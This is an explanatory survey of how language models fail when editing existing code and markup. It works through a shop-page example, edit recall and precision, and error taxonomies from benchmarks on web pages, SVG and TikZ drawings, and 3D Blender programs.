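# How language models fail when editing existing code and markup: misplaced changes, omitted instructions and excess deletion

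## What a correct edit to an existing file requires

Instructed editing means changing an existing file to fit a request in ordinary language. For example, a programmer highlights a function and types "fix this", or a shop owner asks for a grey footer on a web page. A large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text in reply, receives the file and the request and returns a changed version. Models that write good programs from scratch still make mistakes when editing, and the same kinds of mistakes recur across different kinds of files. The models change the wrong component, leave out part of the request, delete too much or too little, or rewrite things nobody asked them to change.

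A request to change an existing web page names the few things that should differ and assumes the rest will stay, whereas a request for a new page can be met by any page that fits the description. *Vector-Bench* (Gupta and Hebbar, 2026), a set of 40 repair tasks on drawings written as code, describes an edit request as a positive requirement plus a large set of negative ones. Its average task has about 5 repairs to make and about 60 objects to leave alone. *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance in everyday programming, using real edit requests collected through a code editor extension. The median user highlighted 138 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) in files that typically ran to about 4,500.

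Being good at writing code does not automatically make a model good at editing it. *LLM Code Customization with Visual Results* (Reux, Acher et al., 2025) describes preliminary trials of a model that other researchers had trained specifically to write diagram code. When asked to edit existing code, the model returned completely different code.

In software verification, the field that proves programs correct, the frame problem is how to establish which properties an operation does not change. *AutoFrame* (2018) describes a common remedy, the frame clause, in which a programmer lists the only things a routine may alter. For example, a routine marked `only balance` may change only the balance. An edit request in plain English has no frame clause, so the model has to infer what to leave unchanged.

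### Artefact, target and preservation

An artefact is an existing file with formal structure. Source code is the familiar case, but the same problems arise in several other formats:

- HTML is the code that structures a web page; it wraps each piece of content in an element, as Mozilla's *HTML basics* explains.
- SVG, in the definition of the standards body W3C, is a language for two-dimensional graphics based on XML, a general notation of nested tags.
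- TikZ is a tool for drawing diagrams by typed commands inside LaTeX, the typesetting system common in the sciences.
- A netlist is a list of a circuit's components and of the points where they connect.
- A slide file, such as a PowerPoint deck, is a bundle of XML documents that record the text boxes and pictures on each slide and their positions.

The target is the part of the file that the model is instructed to change. Preservation means leaving everything else unchanged.

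The requirement to leave the rest of a file "as it was" can be more or less strict. Two SVG files may differ in every line and still draw the same picture, because `white` and `#fff` are the same colour and the order of attributes makes no difference. Gupta and Hebbar run two comparisons. The stricter one ignores only these kinds of difference. The looser one, which decides whether an edit passes, also lets the model rename an object, as long as it does so throughout the file. Neither allows a changed shape or a reordered scene.

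A correct edit sometimes has to change parts of a file that the instruction doesn't mention. If a user asks for green bars in a chart, the legend has to turn green as well. *ChartRevise* (Tang, DeLuca et al., 2026) calls this a coupled update, meaning an unstated change that keeps dependent elements consistent. An edit that omits a coupled update is incomplete, even if it makes every change the user asked for.

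### One request and five outputs

Take a small shop page. A separate stylesheet, `shop.css`, sets the look of everything with the class `card` or `price`.

```html
<div class="card"><h2>Tea</h2><p class="price">£4</p></div>
<div class="card"><h2>Coffee</h2><p class="price">£6</p></div>
<div class="card"><h2>Cocoa</h2><p class="price">£5</p></div>
<footer style="background: white">Open daily</footer>
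```

The request is: "delete the price on the second card, move the third card to the front, make the footer grey". The correct edit looks like this:

```html
<div class="card"><h2>Cocoa</h2><p class="price">£5</p></div>
<div class="card"><h2>Tea</h2><p class="price">£4</p></div>
<div class="card"><h2>Coffee</h2></div>
<footer style="background: grey">Open daily</footer>
```

Suppose instead that a model moves the Cocoa card first and then looks for the second card. Tea is now second, so the model removes its price. This is a locating error, a change to a component other than the one the instruction refers to.

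```html
<div class="card"><h2>Cocoa</h2><p class="price">£5</p></div>
<div class="card"><h2>Tea</h2></div>
<div class="card"><h2>Coffee</h2><p class="price">£6</p></div>
<footer style="background: grey">Open daily</footer>
```

In an omission, the model carries out some of the requested changes and leaves out others. Here it forgets the move:

```html
<div class="card"><h2>Tea</h2><p class="price">£4</p></div>
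<div class="card"><h2>Coffee</h2></div>
<div class="card"><h2>Cocoa</h2><p class="price">£5</p></div>
<footer style="background: grey">Open daily</footer>
```

Over-deletion is the removal of content that the instruction did not ask to have removed. The Coffee price has gone, but so has the rest of the Coffee card:

```html
<div class="card"><h2>Cocoa</h2><p class="price">£5</p></div>
<div class="card"><h2>Tea</h2><p class="price">£4</p></div>
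<footer style="background: grey">Open daily</footer>
```

The last output makes all three changes and also rewrites every class name:

```html
<div class="product"><h2>Cocoa</h2><p class="cost">£5</p></div>
<div class="product"><h2>Tea</h2><p class="cost">£4</p></div>
<div class="product"><h2>Coffee</h2></div>
<footer style="background: grey">Open daily</footer>
```

The text on the page is right, but `shop.css` still refers to `card` and `price`, so the cards lose their styling. If the model had also renamed the classes in the stylesheet, the page would look perfect, but the edit would still be far larger than the request. This would be over-editing, which means making a working change that alters more of the code than the request needs.

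### Edit recall and edit precision

Two ratios separate these failures. Let *G* be the set of required changes and *M* the set of changes that the model made. Then

$$\text{edit recall} = \frac{|G \cap M|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{edit precision} = \frac{|G \cap M|}{|M|}.$$

Recall is the share of required changes that the model made, and precision is the share of its changes that the request required. Each element removed, element moved or attribute rewritten counts as one change. By this count, *G* has three members. Deleting the whole Coffee card counts as three removals (the card, its heading and its price), and the rewritten page has five new class names.

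| Output | Changes made | Of these, required | Edit recall | Edit precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea price deleted instead of Coffee price | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Move left out | 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Whole Coffee card deleted | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3/5 |
| Class names rewritten | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3/8 |
| Correct edit | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

An omission lowers recall, because a member of *G* is missing from *M*. Over-deletion and needless rewriting lower precision, because *M* contains changes that *G* does not. A locating error lowers both. If a model removes the Tea price instead of the Coffee price, *M* lacks a required change and contains an incorrect one. A model that returns the file untouched has a recall of zero, and its precision is undefined because the number of changes made, the denominator, is zero.

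The figures depend on what counts as one change. If the table had treated the loss of the Coffee card as a single deletion, that deletion would not have matched "delete the price", and both ratios would have been 2/3, the same as for the locating error. Researchers on automatic grammar correction have long used these ratios and ran into this problem early. *The CoNLL-2013 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (Ng, Wu and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a learner's sentence that begins "There is no a doubt" and contains two further errors. A system that fixes only the opening should get a recall of 1/3 and a precision of 1. An earlier scorer gave it zero on both, because it recorded the fix as "delete *a*" while the human annotator had written "replace *a doubt* with *doubt*". The shared task's scorer searches for the division into edits that best fits the annotator's. However,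 *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022), a survey of the field, notes that a system still gets no credit for merging corrections that the reference lists separately, even when the resulting sentence is the same.

The usual way to combine the two ratios into one number is their harmonic mean, F1. It gives the forgotten move 0.80 and the deleted card 0.75. These scores are close, even though a shop owner would easily tell the two errors apart.

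### How researchers score an edit

Most code benchmarks run tests. Chi and colleagues count an edit as correct if the result passes every test their team of programmers wrote for the task. This method allows for different solutions, but tests are hard to write for real requests. Users of the extension had accepted 2,672 edits, about 1,700 of them in Python or JavaScript. After the team removed near-duplicates, trivial requests and matters of style, about 470 remained, and the team built working tests for 109 of these.

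A test also checks only what its writer thought of. A test for Cocoa in first place, a grey footer and no £6 anywhere would pass both the page with the missing Coffee card and the page with the rewritten class names. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) reports repairs that pass their tests but rewrite far more than the bug requires. In *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found that tests rarely check whether obsolete code has been removed.

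Comparison with a reference change, usually one that a developer made, can catch both problems. Ebrahimi and colleagues compute recall over deletions alone, with the lines that the developer removed as *G*. *Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026) uses two looser measures. An output passes the first, "edit match", if it contains all of the developer's changes, even if it also contains others, so the rewritten class names would pass. The second, relative edit error, is the number of the model's edits minus the number of the developer's, divided by the number of the developer's. In the units of the table above, the rewritten class names score 5/3. Deleting the Tea price scores a perfect zero because the model made the right number of changes, even though one was in the wrong place.

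A more basic problem with references is that most requests have more than one right answer. `grey` and `#888` would both satisfy the shop owner. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore use the developer's version as a point of comparison and do not treat a mismatch alone as proof of error. Reux and colleagues wrote references that accept a range of values, such as a circle radius anywhere from 10 to 30, and supplied several versions of some solutions. An annotator who reviewed 300 model outputs by eye still found 13 correct solutions that the references had missed. References can also be wrong. Tang and colleagues show one from an existing chart benchmark that carries out the request but also rewrites the chart's title, which the instruction never mentions. A model that left the title alone would lose marks.

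*Vector-Bench* scores repair and preservation separately. An output passes if it is a valid SVG file, every requested repair falls within a set tolerance of a hidden target, and the rest of the document matches the target. The tolerance is always smaller than the original defect, so a model cannot pass by leaving the defect in place. Gupta and Hebbar checked the scorer on outputs they made themselves. The untouched input scored 100% on preservation and zero on repair. A perfect repair with one stray change to a protected object scored 100% on repair but failed overall.

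Of 1,360 outputs from 34 models, 679 made at least one of the repairs and only 32 passed. Part of that gap is due to a length limit, which 37.8% of the outputs hit, rather than poor editing. The scorer does not run browser layout, scripts or animation, and Gupta and Hebbar did not test its verdicts against those of human reviewers.

When no program can decide whether an edit is correct, researchers use human or model judges. Tang and colleagues set a fixed list of explicit requirements and coupled updates for each chart, and a judge model checks the code for each item. An edit is exact only if the program runs and draws the chart, the edit meets every requirement and makes every coupled update, and it contains no gratuitous changes, meaning changes that are neither requested nor necessary. The judge's verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 93% of the outputs the reviewers audited. Some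 of the disagreements were about elements that overlapped in the drawn chart, which the judge couldn't detect because it read only the code.

A weighted average is more lenient, sometimes with odd results. *Omni2Web* (Han, Xing and colleagues, 2026) asked models to edit web pages from screen recordings with spoken requests. A judge scored each model on finding the right element, making the change, handling revisions and leaving everything else undamaged. Nemotron 3 Nano scored 0.04 out of 100 for making the requested changes but 16.64 overall. About 14 of those points came from the no-damage score, which is high for a model that does almost nothing.

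Judges that work from pictures also often miss changes. Reux and colleagues showed two older models correct solutions and asked whether the instruction had been applied. Llama 3.2 Vision, which saw only the edited picture, wrongly answered no for 51 of 100 solutions, and GPT-4o mini, which also saw the original, did so for 28. Newer models are better at this but still miss a lot. For *DiffSpot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one style property of one element on a web page and gave 13 models before-and-after screenshots. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified 40.7% of the changes. The median model identified only 4% of changes in line height. Human reviewers aren't a neutral standard either. Zhang and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people's ability to notice a change depended on where their attention was and what the change meant, not just on how many pixels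 differed.

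## How researchers classify failed edits

A benchmark score shows how many edits failed but not what went wrong, so researchers read the failed outputs and sort them into a set of categories called an error taxonomy. Two taxonomies from 2025, one for drawings and one for web pages, distinguish most of the failures that later studies report, though the boundaries between their categories differ.

### How an error taxonomy is made

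Researchers usually start with a sample, because reading every output takes too long. For *DesignBench*, a set of web-page tasks, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) read a random quarter of their results. Researchers first describe each failure in their own words rather than choosing from a fixed list, which social scientists call open coding. They then group the descriptions, define each group, and use the resulting list, called a codebook, to label the failures. Researchers can keep sampling until nothing new turns up. Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) did this in *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* when they studied how models respond to feedback on an edited drawing, and stopped after 138 cases.

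A codebook is reliable if two people who apply it separately give the same failure the same label. The raw share of matching labels is too generous, since some matches happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of failures on which the two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose both label 70% of failures "wrong edit" and 30% "omission". They would agree by chance on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of failures. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is only 0.52. A related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, also handles more than two labellers, ratings on a scale, and items that only some labellers rated. For both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

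Studies often report agreement figures that don't cover their specific failure categories. Xiao and colleagues settled their categories by discussion until everyone agreed, so there are no independent labels to compare. The kappas they report, 0.86 for editing and 0.84 for repair, come from five doctoral students checking an automatic judge's scores. *3DCodeEdit* (2026), a benchmark of edits to programs that build 3D objects, used a model to label failures in which the program ran but the result was wrong. On 150 of these, the model's labels and one author's had a kappa of 0.71 for the five broad stages at which an edit can go wrong. That figure doesn't cover the 23 finer categories within those stages.

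### Failures in drawing edits

In May 2025, Reux and colleagues published vTikZ, a benchmark of 100 edits to 45 TikZ drawings (10 animals and 35 scientific diagrams). Of the edits, 62 change something, 25 add something and 13 remove something. One edit adds a third pair of wings to a bee. The drawings average only 63 lines of code, but it's hard to tell which lines draw which part of the picture.

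An output succeeds if its code matches a reference solution or if it produces exactly the same image as one, however different its code is. A reference solution can allow ranges of numbers, as described earlier, any colour from a list, and any variable name that the model uses in the right places. A separate location measure records whether the model changed every line that the reference changed. This is a strict form of edit recall, and extra changes elsewhere don't affect it.

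The best model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, edited all the right lines in about 60% of tasks but succeeded in only 28%, so in many tasks it made the wrong change in the right place. The 28% is generous because it counts the best of five attempts at each task. The best result among models with a single attempt was 13%. GPT-4o made one more successful edit when it was shown the picture as well as the code.

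The 300 outputs that the annotator reviewed were pooled from all the models, and 75 of them were correct. The other 225 fell into six groups:

| Failure | Outputs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature not found | 67 | Changes the colour of the wrong part |
| Feature found, wrong edit | 65 | Adds two pairs of wings instead of one |
| Not all features found | 41 | Removes a container but not everything in it |
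| Instruction or code not understood | 20 | Told to make a shark blue, colours every feature blue |
| Too many features edited | 19 | Changes the right part and some unrelated ones |
| No modifications | 13 | Returns the original code |

Failures to find the right part (30%) and failures to edit it correctly (29%) were almost equally common. All 300 outputs compiled, so these counts exclude compilation failures. This matters little for GPT-4o, whose selected outputs all compiled, but the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced code that did not compile in 18% of tasks. The unchanged files came from the smaller and weaker models.

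These results are now out of date. In 2026, Reux and colleagues reused the same 100 tasks, after correcting unclear instructions, and had eight people rate the outputs by eye. Gemini 3 Flash got about 75 edits perfectly right on its first attempt. Rounds of feedback raised this to at most 85, with a checker that compared each output with ones people had already marked as perfect, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. Qwen3-VL-30B, a much smaller open model, got 20 to 24 perfectly right on its first attempt.

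The rise from 28% to 75% partly reflects clearer instructions and a different scoring method. But Qwen still scored low under the same conditions, so these changes alone did not make the tasks easy. The raters agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.90, but that figure rests on the few outputs that had more than one rater, since 4,289 ratings covered 3,907 distinct outputs. The raters scored each output from 1 to 5 without classifying its failures, so the study does not show how Gemini's remaining errors divide among the six groups.

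### Editing, repair and generation on web pages

Xiao and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 on three kinds of task. In generation (430 tasks), the model writes a page from a picture of it. In editing (359 tasks), it changes an existing page as a user asks. In repair (111 tasks), it must find and fix a visible defect in a page, such as overlapping text. The edit requests came from the public histories of projects on two web-building services, which record a user's instruction and the versions of the page before and after it. Five doctoral students kept only the clear instructions that had excellent results.

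For editing and repair, the team defined six types of failure:

- **Compile error:** the changed code does not compile.
- **No edit or repair:** the model changes nothing.
- **Wrong objects:** it changes the wrong elements.
- **Wrong edit or repair:** it changes the right elements in the wrong way.
- **Partial edit or repair:** it makes only some of the required changes.
- **Unnecessary modification:** it makes changes beyond the request.

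Failures in generation fall into seven types: compile errors, a disordered layout, missing elements, and elements with the wrong position, colour, text or size. The most common were wrong size, missing elements and wrong position. In editing, the most common failures were unnecessary modifications, partial edits and wrong edits. In repair, the models most often made no repair, the wrong repair or only a partial one. One likely reason is that they often couldn't identify the defect. When Xiao and colleagues asked them to, they were right 27% of the time on average, and the best model, GPT-4o, was right 40% of the time.

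Models fail differently when generating and when editing, but the choice of categories exaggerates the difference. "Unnecessary modification" can occur only in editing, because a page written from scratch has no original to preserve. A button that comes out too large counts as "wrong element size" in generation but as the broader "wrong edit" in editing, so the two lists can't show whether models misjudge sizes more often in generation than in editing.

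The same study shows why researchers need failure labels as well as a numerical score. For each edit, Xiao and colleagues divided the number of changes that the model and the reference had in common by the total number of different changes that either made. Like F1, this score is similar for an omission and an over-deletion. On the shop page, it is 2/3 for the forgotten move and 3/5 for the deleted Coffee card. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models tested, averaged between 0.56 and 0.77 depending on the web framework. A score in that range could result from omissions, extra changes or a different valid solution.

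### Five schemes side by side

Later taxonomies cover other tasks. *WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors in generating, editing and repairing web pages. *AiXapply* (2026) has six categories of error for small models that merge a ready-made change into a complete file. The table matches the categories in these two schemes with those in *3DCodeEdit* and the two schemes from 2025. The matches are approximate because few definitions are identical.

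| Kind of failure | Reux and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues | Lei and colleagues | *3DCodeEdit* | *AiXapply* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating error | Feature not found | Wrong objects | – | Edit to code that does not draw the named part | Wrong position |
| Spatial error | Feature found, wrong edit | Wrong edit | Layout; spacing or sizing | Part collides, floats or has the wrong size | – |
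| Other wrong change to the target | Feature found, wrong edit | Wrong edit | Logic error | Bug in new code | Patch incorrect |
| Omission | Not all features found | Partial edit | Feature missing or incomplete | Change not attempted | Patch incomplete |
| Incomplete propagation | Not all features found | Partial edit | – | Dependent code undoes or distorts the edit | – |
| Change outside the target | Too many features edited | Unnecessary modification | New defect introduced (repair only) | Overreach; unasked rewrite that breaks working code | Side effect outside the patch |
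| File unchanged | No modifications | No edit | Feature missing; defect not addressed (repair only) | – | Patch not applied |
| Misunderstood request | Not understood | – | Separate label for the cause | Different part or relation built | – |
| Unusable output | Not in the sample | Compile error | Page crash; blocking error | Wrong command; malformed reply | Output invalid |

Similar names can refer to different failures. In *AiXapply*, "wrong position" means that the model put the right code in the wrong place in the file. In the generation tasks of Xiao and colleagues, "wrong element position" means that an element appears in the wrong place on the page.

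Researchers usually group incomplete propagation with ordinary omissions. *SAFEdit* (2026), a study of a system that divides an edit among several model agents, puts it in a separate category called "context misalignment". The paper's example is a model that renames a function but leaves the old name in calls to it.

None of the five schemes in the table has a category for deletion. When a model wrongly removes or keeps content, the error has to be classified as a partial edit, a wrong edit or a side effect. Readers therefore can't tell from these counts how often models delete too much or too little.

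### Where the schemes disagree

The half-removed container fits two categories. Reux and colleagues put it under "not all features found", which makes it an omission, because the model made some of the required changes and missed others. A study of deletion would count it as deletion avoidance, because code that should have been removed is still there. Ebrahimi and colleagues' measure, recall over deleted lines, would also count it as a missed deletion. Both descriptions are correct, since the first is based on the whole request and the second only on removals.

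The label also depends on what the user meant. Someone who asks to remove a box around some text may want to keep the text. If so, the output that Reux and colleagues marked as a failure would be correct, and removing the text would be over-deletion.

Some categories depend on a guess about why the model failed. In Reux and colleagues' bee example of possible mistakes, one model makes the antennae bigger, which they attribute to misreading the instruction, and another adds an extra pair, which they attribute to not finding the wings in the code. Yet both outputs change the antennae instead of the wings, so judged by the result alone, both are locating errors. The blue shark could likewise be a misunderstanding, a case of too many features edited, or even a fair reading of "make the shark blue". Lei and colleagues label the visible error and its supposed cause separately, so a doubtful guess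 about the cause at least doesn't change the error count.

*Coherence Collapse* (2026) has the same difficulty with code. It sorts 914 failed edits that a coding agent (a model that can search files and run commands) made in response to real bug reports. Two of its categories, "coherence collapse" and "semantic error", describe wrong code in the right place. The study separates them by how much of the edit's text overlaps with the correct fix, and acknowledges that this is a practical rule, not evidence that the failures arise differently.

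The schemes also differ on whether a harmless extra change is a failure. Suppose a model changes the bee correctly but also renames every variable and reorders the code. vTikZ counts the edit as a success if the picture is identical to that of a reference solution. *3DCodeEdit* also judges results from pictures, and its category for unrequested rewrites covers only those that break something. *AiXapply* counts any unintended change outside the patch as a failure, and Xiao and colleagues do the same for any change beyond the request. One study can therefore report frequent over-editing in outputs where another would report none.

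New tasks also produce failures that the older lists didn't include. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) asked models to infer the edit a developer was making to AI-written code. In 71% of the errors by frontier models, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, the model undid the developer's change and restored the original version. Xiao and colleagues could call this an unnecessary modification, but that label leaves out the fact that the model reversed the edit it was supposed to continue.

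### Why the shares cannot be compared

The share of each failure type in these studies can't be used to tell whether omissions have become more or less common, even when both studies cover web-page editing. Xiao and colleagues found that unnecessary modifications were among the most common failures, whereas Lei and colleagues found that missing and incomplete features made up most of the errors. But Xiao and colleagues used users' follow-up requests, such as changes of colour, text or position, while Lei and colleagues asked for whole new components, such as a shopping cart or a text editor. The typical model changed between 646 and 1,976 lines in Lei and colleagues' tasks, and large additions give a model many more chances to leave something out. Their editing categories also don't cover unrequested changes that do no visible harm.

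Error counts also depend on a benchmark's mix of operations. Deletions are 6% of the editing tasks in *DesignBench* and 13% of those in vTikZ. *NetlistBench* (2026) found that models removed components from circuit files more reliably than they attached them, so a benchmark with more attachments will record more structural errors from the same model.

"Finding the right place" also varies in difficulty. In vTikZ, it means finding a few lines of code in a short drawing. In *Coherence Collapse*, the agent searches a whole software project, and 17.6% of the failures are edits to the wrong function in the right file. A scheme that checked only the file would have counted these as correctly located.

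Newer models fail differently, at least on some tasks. In *3DCodeEdit*, misjudged shapes account for 18% of failures among the weakest models and about 40% among the stronger ones. The mix of failures can vary less on bug fixes. In *Coherence Collapse*, the share of semantic errors stayed between 27% and 37% across models. Training can also replace one kind of failure with another. After *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* trained models on real developer edits, the models tended to rely too heavily on the developer's change, and in 26% of errors they left the code unchanged.

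Studies also differ in who or what labelled the failures. One annotator reviewed the vTikZ outputs, and a team labelled those in *DesignBench* by consensus. *SAFEdit* used GPT-4.1, and *3DCodeEdit* used Gemini 3.8 Flash, with fixed rules for programs that did not run. No study has given the same failures to all of these labellers, so nobody can tell whether a difference in results comes from the models or the labellers.

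The share of failures in each category depends partly on whether a study labels each output or each error. Suppose ten outputs each leave out a requested change, and five of them also damage something else. If each output gets one label and omission takes priority, omissions make up 100% of the failures. If each error gets its own label, as in *WebCompass*, they make up 67%. The six vTikZ counts add up to 225, one label per output, so a drawing with two faults is counted only once. *3DCodeEdit* also gives each output one label, for the earliest stage at which the edit went wrong. If a model misreads the program and also builds the wrong shape, the edit counts only as a misreading. This may explain part of the rise in shape errors among stronger models, since an output can be labeled a shape error only if it passed the earlier stages.

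A type of failure can make up a larger share of a model's failures even as it becomes rarer. Suppose a model fails 60 of 100 edits, and 12 of those failures (20%) are omissions. If its successor fails 20 of 100 edits and 8 of those failures are omissions, the share doubles to 40%, even though the number of omissions fell from 12 to 8. To show whether models are improving, a study would have to report each type of failure as a share of all attempted edits, using the same tasks and labelling rule for every model.

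## Finding the right component and predicting where a change will put it

To move one wing of a butterfly drawn in code, a model has to find the line that draws that wing and then predict how changing the numbers on that line will change the picture. A mistake in the first step is a locating error, and a mistake in the second is a spatial error. People often call both abilities spatial reasoning, but a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

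### How code hides the picture

In this SVG drawing, two triangles stand for the wings and an ellipse for the body:

```svg
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 100">
  <g transform="translate(50 50)">
    <path d="M0 0 L-30 -15 L-30 15 Z"/>
    <path d="M0 0 L-30 -15 L-30 15 Z" transform="scale(-1 1)"/>
    <ellipse rx="5" ry="20"/>
  </g>
</svg>
```

Nothing in the file is named "wing". The letters and numbers after `d=` are path data, a list of pen movements that trace a shape. Both wings have the same path data, and the second is on the right of the body only because `scale(-1 1)` mirrors it. The outer `transform` then shifts the whole butterfly 50 units right and 50 down, so the coordinates in the paths don't match the wings' positions on the page.

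Suppose a user asks to move the right-hand wing 5 units to the right. If a model shifts the first path, it moves the wrong wing. If it finds the second path but writes `scale(-1 1) translate(5 0)`, it moves the correct wing to the left, because SVG applies these operations from right to left and mirrors the shift along with the wing. The wing's outer edge moves from x = 80 to x = 75. Writing `translate(5 0) scale(-1 1)` instead moves the edge to x = 85, as the user wanted.

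The same thing happens in three dimensions. *3DCodeEdit* describes an edit that should have tilted a rail backwards. The model added a rotation, which combined with a later transform in the program and tilted the rail forwards.

Loops cause a different difficulty because one line can draw several components. A program can draw a flower with four petals by running the same line four times, turning the petal a further 90 degrees each time. No line draws only the top petal, so colouring it red requires an exception inside the loop. The model also has to identify which pass draws that petal. If the first petal points right, the top one is second in TikZ, where angles run anticlockwise, but fourth in SVG, where they run clockwise.

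Clear names help a model find the right component, but not predict where a change will put it. If the second path were called `right_wing`, any model could find it but would still have to work out which way a shift moves it.

### Early results on SVG drawings

*SVGEditBench V2* (Nishina and Matsui, 2025) turns pairs of similar emojis into 1,683 editing tasks. The first emoji of each pair is the file to edit and the second is the target. GPT-4o wrote the instructions for turning one into the other, and the researchers removed the bad ones by hand. The instructions refer to objects by name, whereas those in the benchmark's first version, from 2024, referred to shapes by colour, which ordinary software can search for.

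The 22 models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, succeeded mostly at simple tasks, such as deleting an element or moving it with a `transform`. They tended to avoid path data, which for a curved shape is a long string of coordinates. When asked to change the "7" on a keycap to a "9", Gemini 1.0 Pro left the 7 in place and put a "9" on top of it as a text element, which takes its shape from a font, so the model didn't have to write any curves. Models that did rewrite path data often broke the shape, and the elements they added often didn't line up with the rest of the drawing.

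On three of the study's four measures, the untouched original scored better than the models' edits. Its average pixel error against the target was 0.061, compared with 0.070 for the best models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash). However, these averages don't show how many edits failed. The target is one particular emoji from a professional set, and a good 9 in a slightly different place would also raise the pixel error.

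In *SVGenius*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reading and editing separately. They sorted 300 icons into three difficulty levels by the number of paths, control points and complex drawing commands. To test reading, they gave models each icon's code and asked multiple-choice questions about colours, shapes, positions and quantities. GPT-4o answered 83% correctly for easy icons and 42% for hard ones, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 80% to 33%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

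Editing accuracy fell too, though less steeply. Claude's accuracy on style changes, such as moving an element, recolouring it or adding an outline, fell from 80% on easy icons to 53% on hard ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 78% to 43%. On repairs to faulty SVG code, Claude's accuracy fell only from 76% to 69%, perhaps because a model can often fix a malformed tag without knowing what the drawing looks like, but GPT-4o's fell from 74% to 51%.

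Both studies are from the first half of 2025, so the best models in them are well behind today's. Gupta and Hebbar's 2026 SVG repair tasks were also very hard for models, but the length limit makes it difficult to tell how much poor spatial judgement contributed. The clearest recent evidence comes from edits to three-dimensional objects.

### Editing three-dimensional objects

*3DCodeEdit*, from October 2026, has 108 programs for Blender, a 3D modelling tool. Each one builds a whole object, such as a chair, a cottage or a gear, and half of them are longer than 440 lines. The benchmark's 2,592 tasks cover six types of edit. The table shows the pass rates of the two best models and the average for all 17 models in the main test.

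| Type of edit | Example | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One property of a part | Open a fridge door to about 45 degrees | 96.5% | 95.6% | 82.9% |
| One part rebuilt | Make a fish's back fin a semicircle, twice as tall | 76.9% | 71.3% | 43.5% |
| Two parts rebuilt | Give a monitor stand a thicker oval base and a taller arch | 64.4% | 65.3% | 32.0% |
| Structure | Turn an armchair into a rocking chair | 58.6% | 59.3% | 24.6% |
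| New style | Turn a log cabin into a stepped adobe building | 52.5% | 57.6% | 16.8% |
| New scene | Put a wineglass on a laboratory bench under a gantry | 70.8% | 65.7% | 22.5% |
| All | | 69.9% | 69.1% | 37.1% |

The editing model receives only the program and the instruction. Software then draws the original and edited objects from the same six viewpoints. A judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compares the pictures and answers one yes-or-no question about each requested change and another about whether the rest of the object is intact. The edit passes only if every answer is yes.

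The team reworded 787 tasks because the requests were unclear. For example, "about 50% larger" could refer to the diameter of a hole or its area, and "front" could mean the front of the object or the side nearest the viewer. Few of the failures should therefore be due to a request with two possible readings.

The judge agreed with a human on 90.4% of 210 answers. If its errors were independent, it would get at least one answer wrong in about 40% of five-question tasks, and one wrong "no" is enough to fail a correct edit. The models' scores are therefore approximate, although the ranking of nine models barely changed when the more accurate GPT-6.1-sol acted as judge.

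Structural edits are harder partly because each is judged on six questions, compared with two for an edit to one property, so there are more ways to fail. But the extra questions explain only a small part of the gap. If Claude Opus 5.5 had met each requirement of a structural edit as reliably as it met those of the simplest edits, it would have passed about 90% of structural edits instead of 58.6%.

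The best score on a subset of 312 tasks rose from 9.0% in November 2024 to 40.1% in March 2026 and 67.6% in September 2026. The two best models fail on partly different tasks, and for 82.6% of the tasks in the full set, at least one of them passed.

### Where the 3D edits go wrong

To find out why edits failed, the team classified every failure of 76 configurations on the smaller set of tasks. The configurations consist of 44 models plus extra settings for nine of them that change how long the model reasons before answering. Each failure gets a label for the first stage at which the edit went wrong:

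- **Instruction:** the model misunderstands or skips part of the request.
- **Program:** it misunderstands how the existing code builds the object.
- **Code:** it writes code that crashes, contains an ordinary bug or has no effect.
- **Geometric foresight:** the code runs and changes the intended part, but the shape is wrong.
- **Visibility:** the change is there but is too thin or too hidden to see.

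A second label identifies the specific mistake, such as a part that floats in the air. The kappa of 0.71 given earlier measures agreement with human labels only for the stages.

Among the weakest configurations, 82% of failures occur in the first three stages, so most failed edits go wrong before the model has to predict a shape. Among the strongest, 57% occur in those stages, and geometric foresight is the most common single stage of failure. The study concludes that as models improve, their failures shift from understanding and coding to geometry.

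However, these are shares of failures, and stronger models fail less often. The last two columns of this table convert the shares into rough rates across all attempted edits, using the lowest and highest possible failure rates in each band.

| Edits passed | Program, share of failures | Geometry, share of failures | Program, share of all edits | Geometry, share of all edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
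| Under 20% | 34% | 18% | 27–34% | 14–18% |
| 20–40% | 29% | 37% | 17–23% | 22–30% |
| 40–55% | 24% | 42% | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| 55% or more | 27% | 39% | 7–12% | 10–18% |

Failures to understand the program become steadily rarer as models improve. Wrong shapes first become more common, because more edits get far enough to produce a shape, and then less common. The strongest configurations build the wrong shape about as often as the weakest ones. Wrong shapes make up most of the strongest configurations' failures because the other kinds have declined so much.

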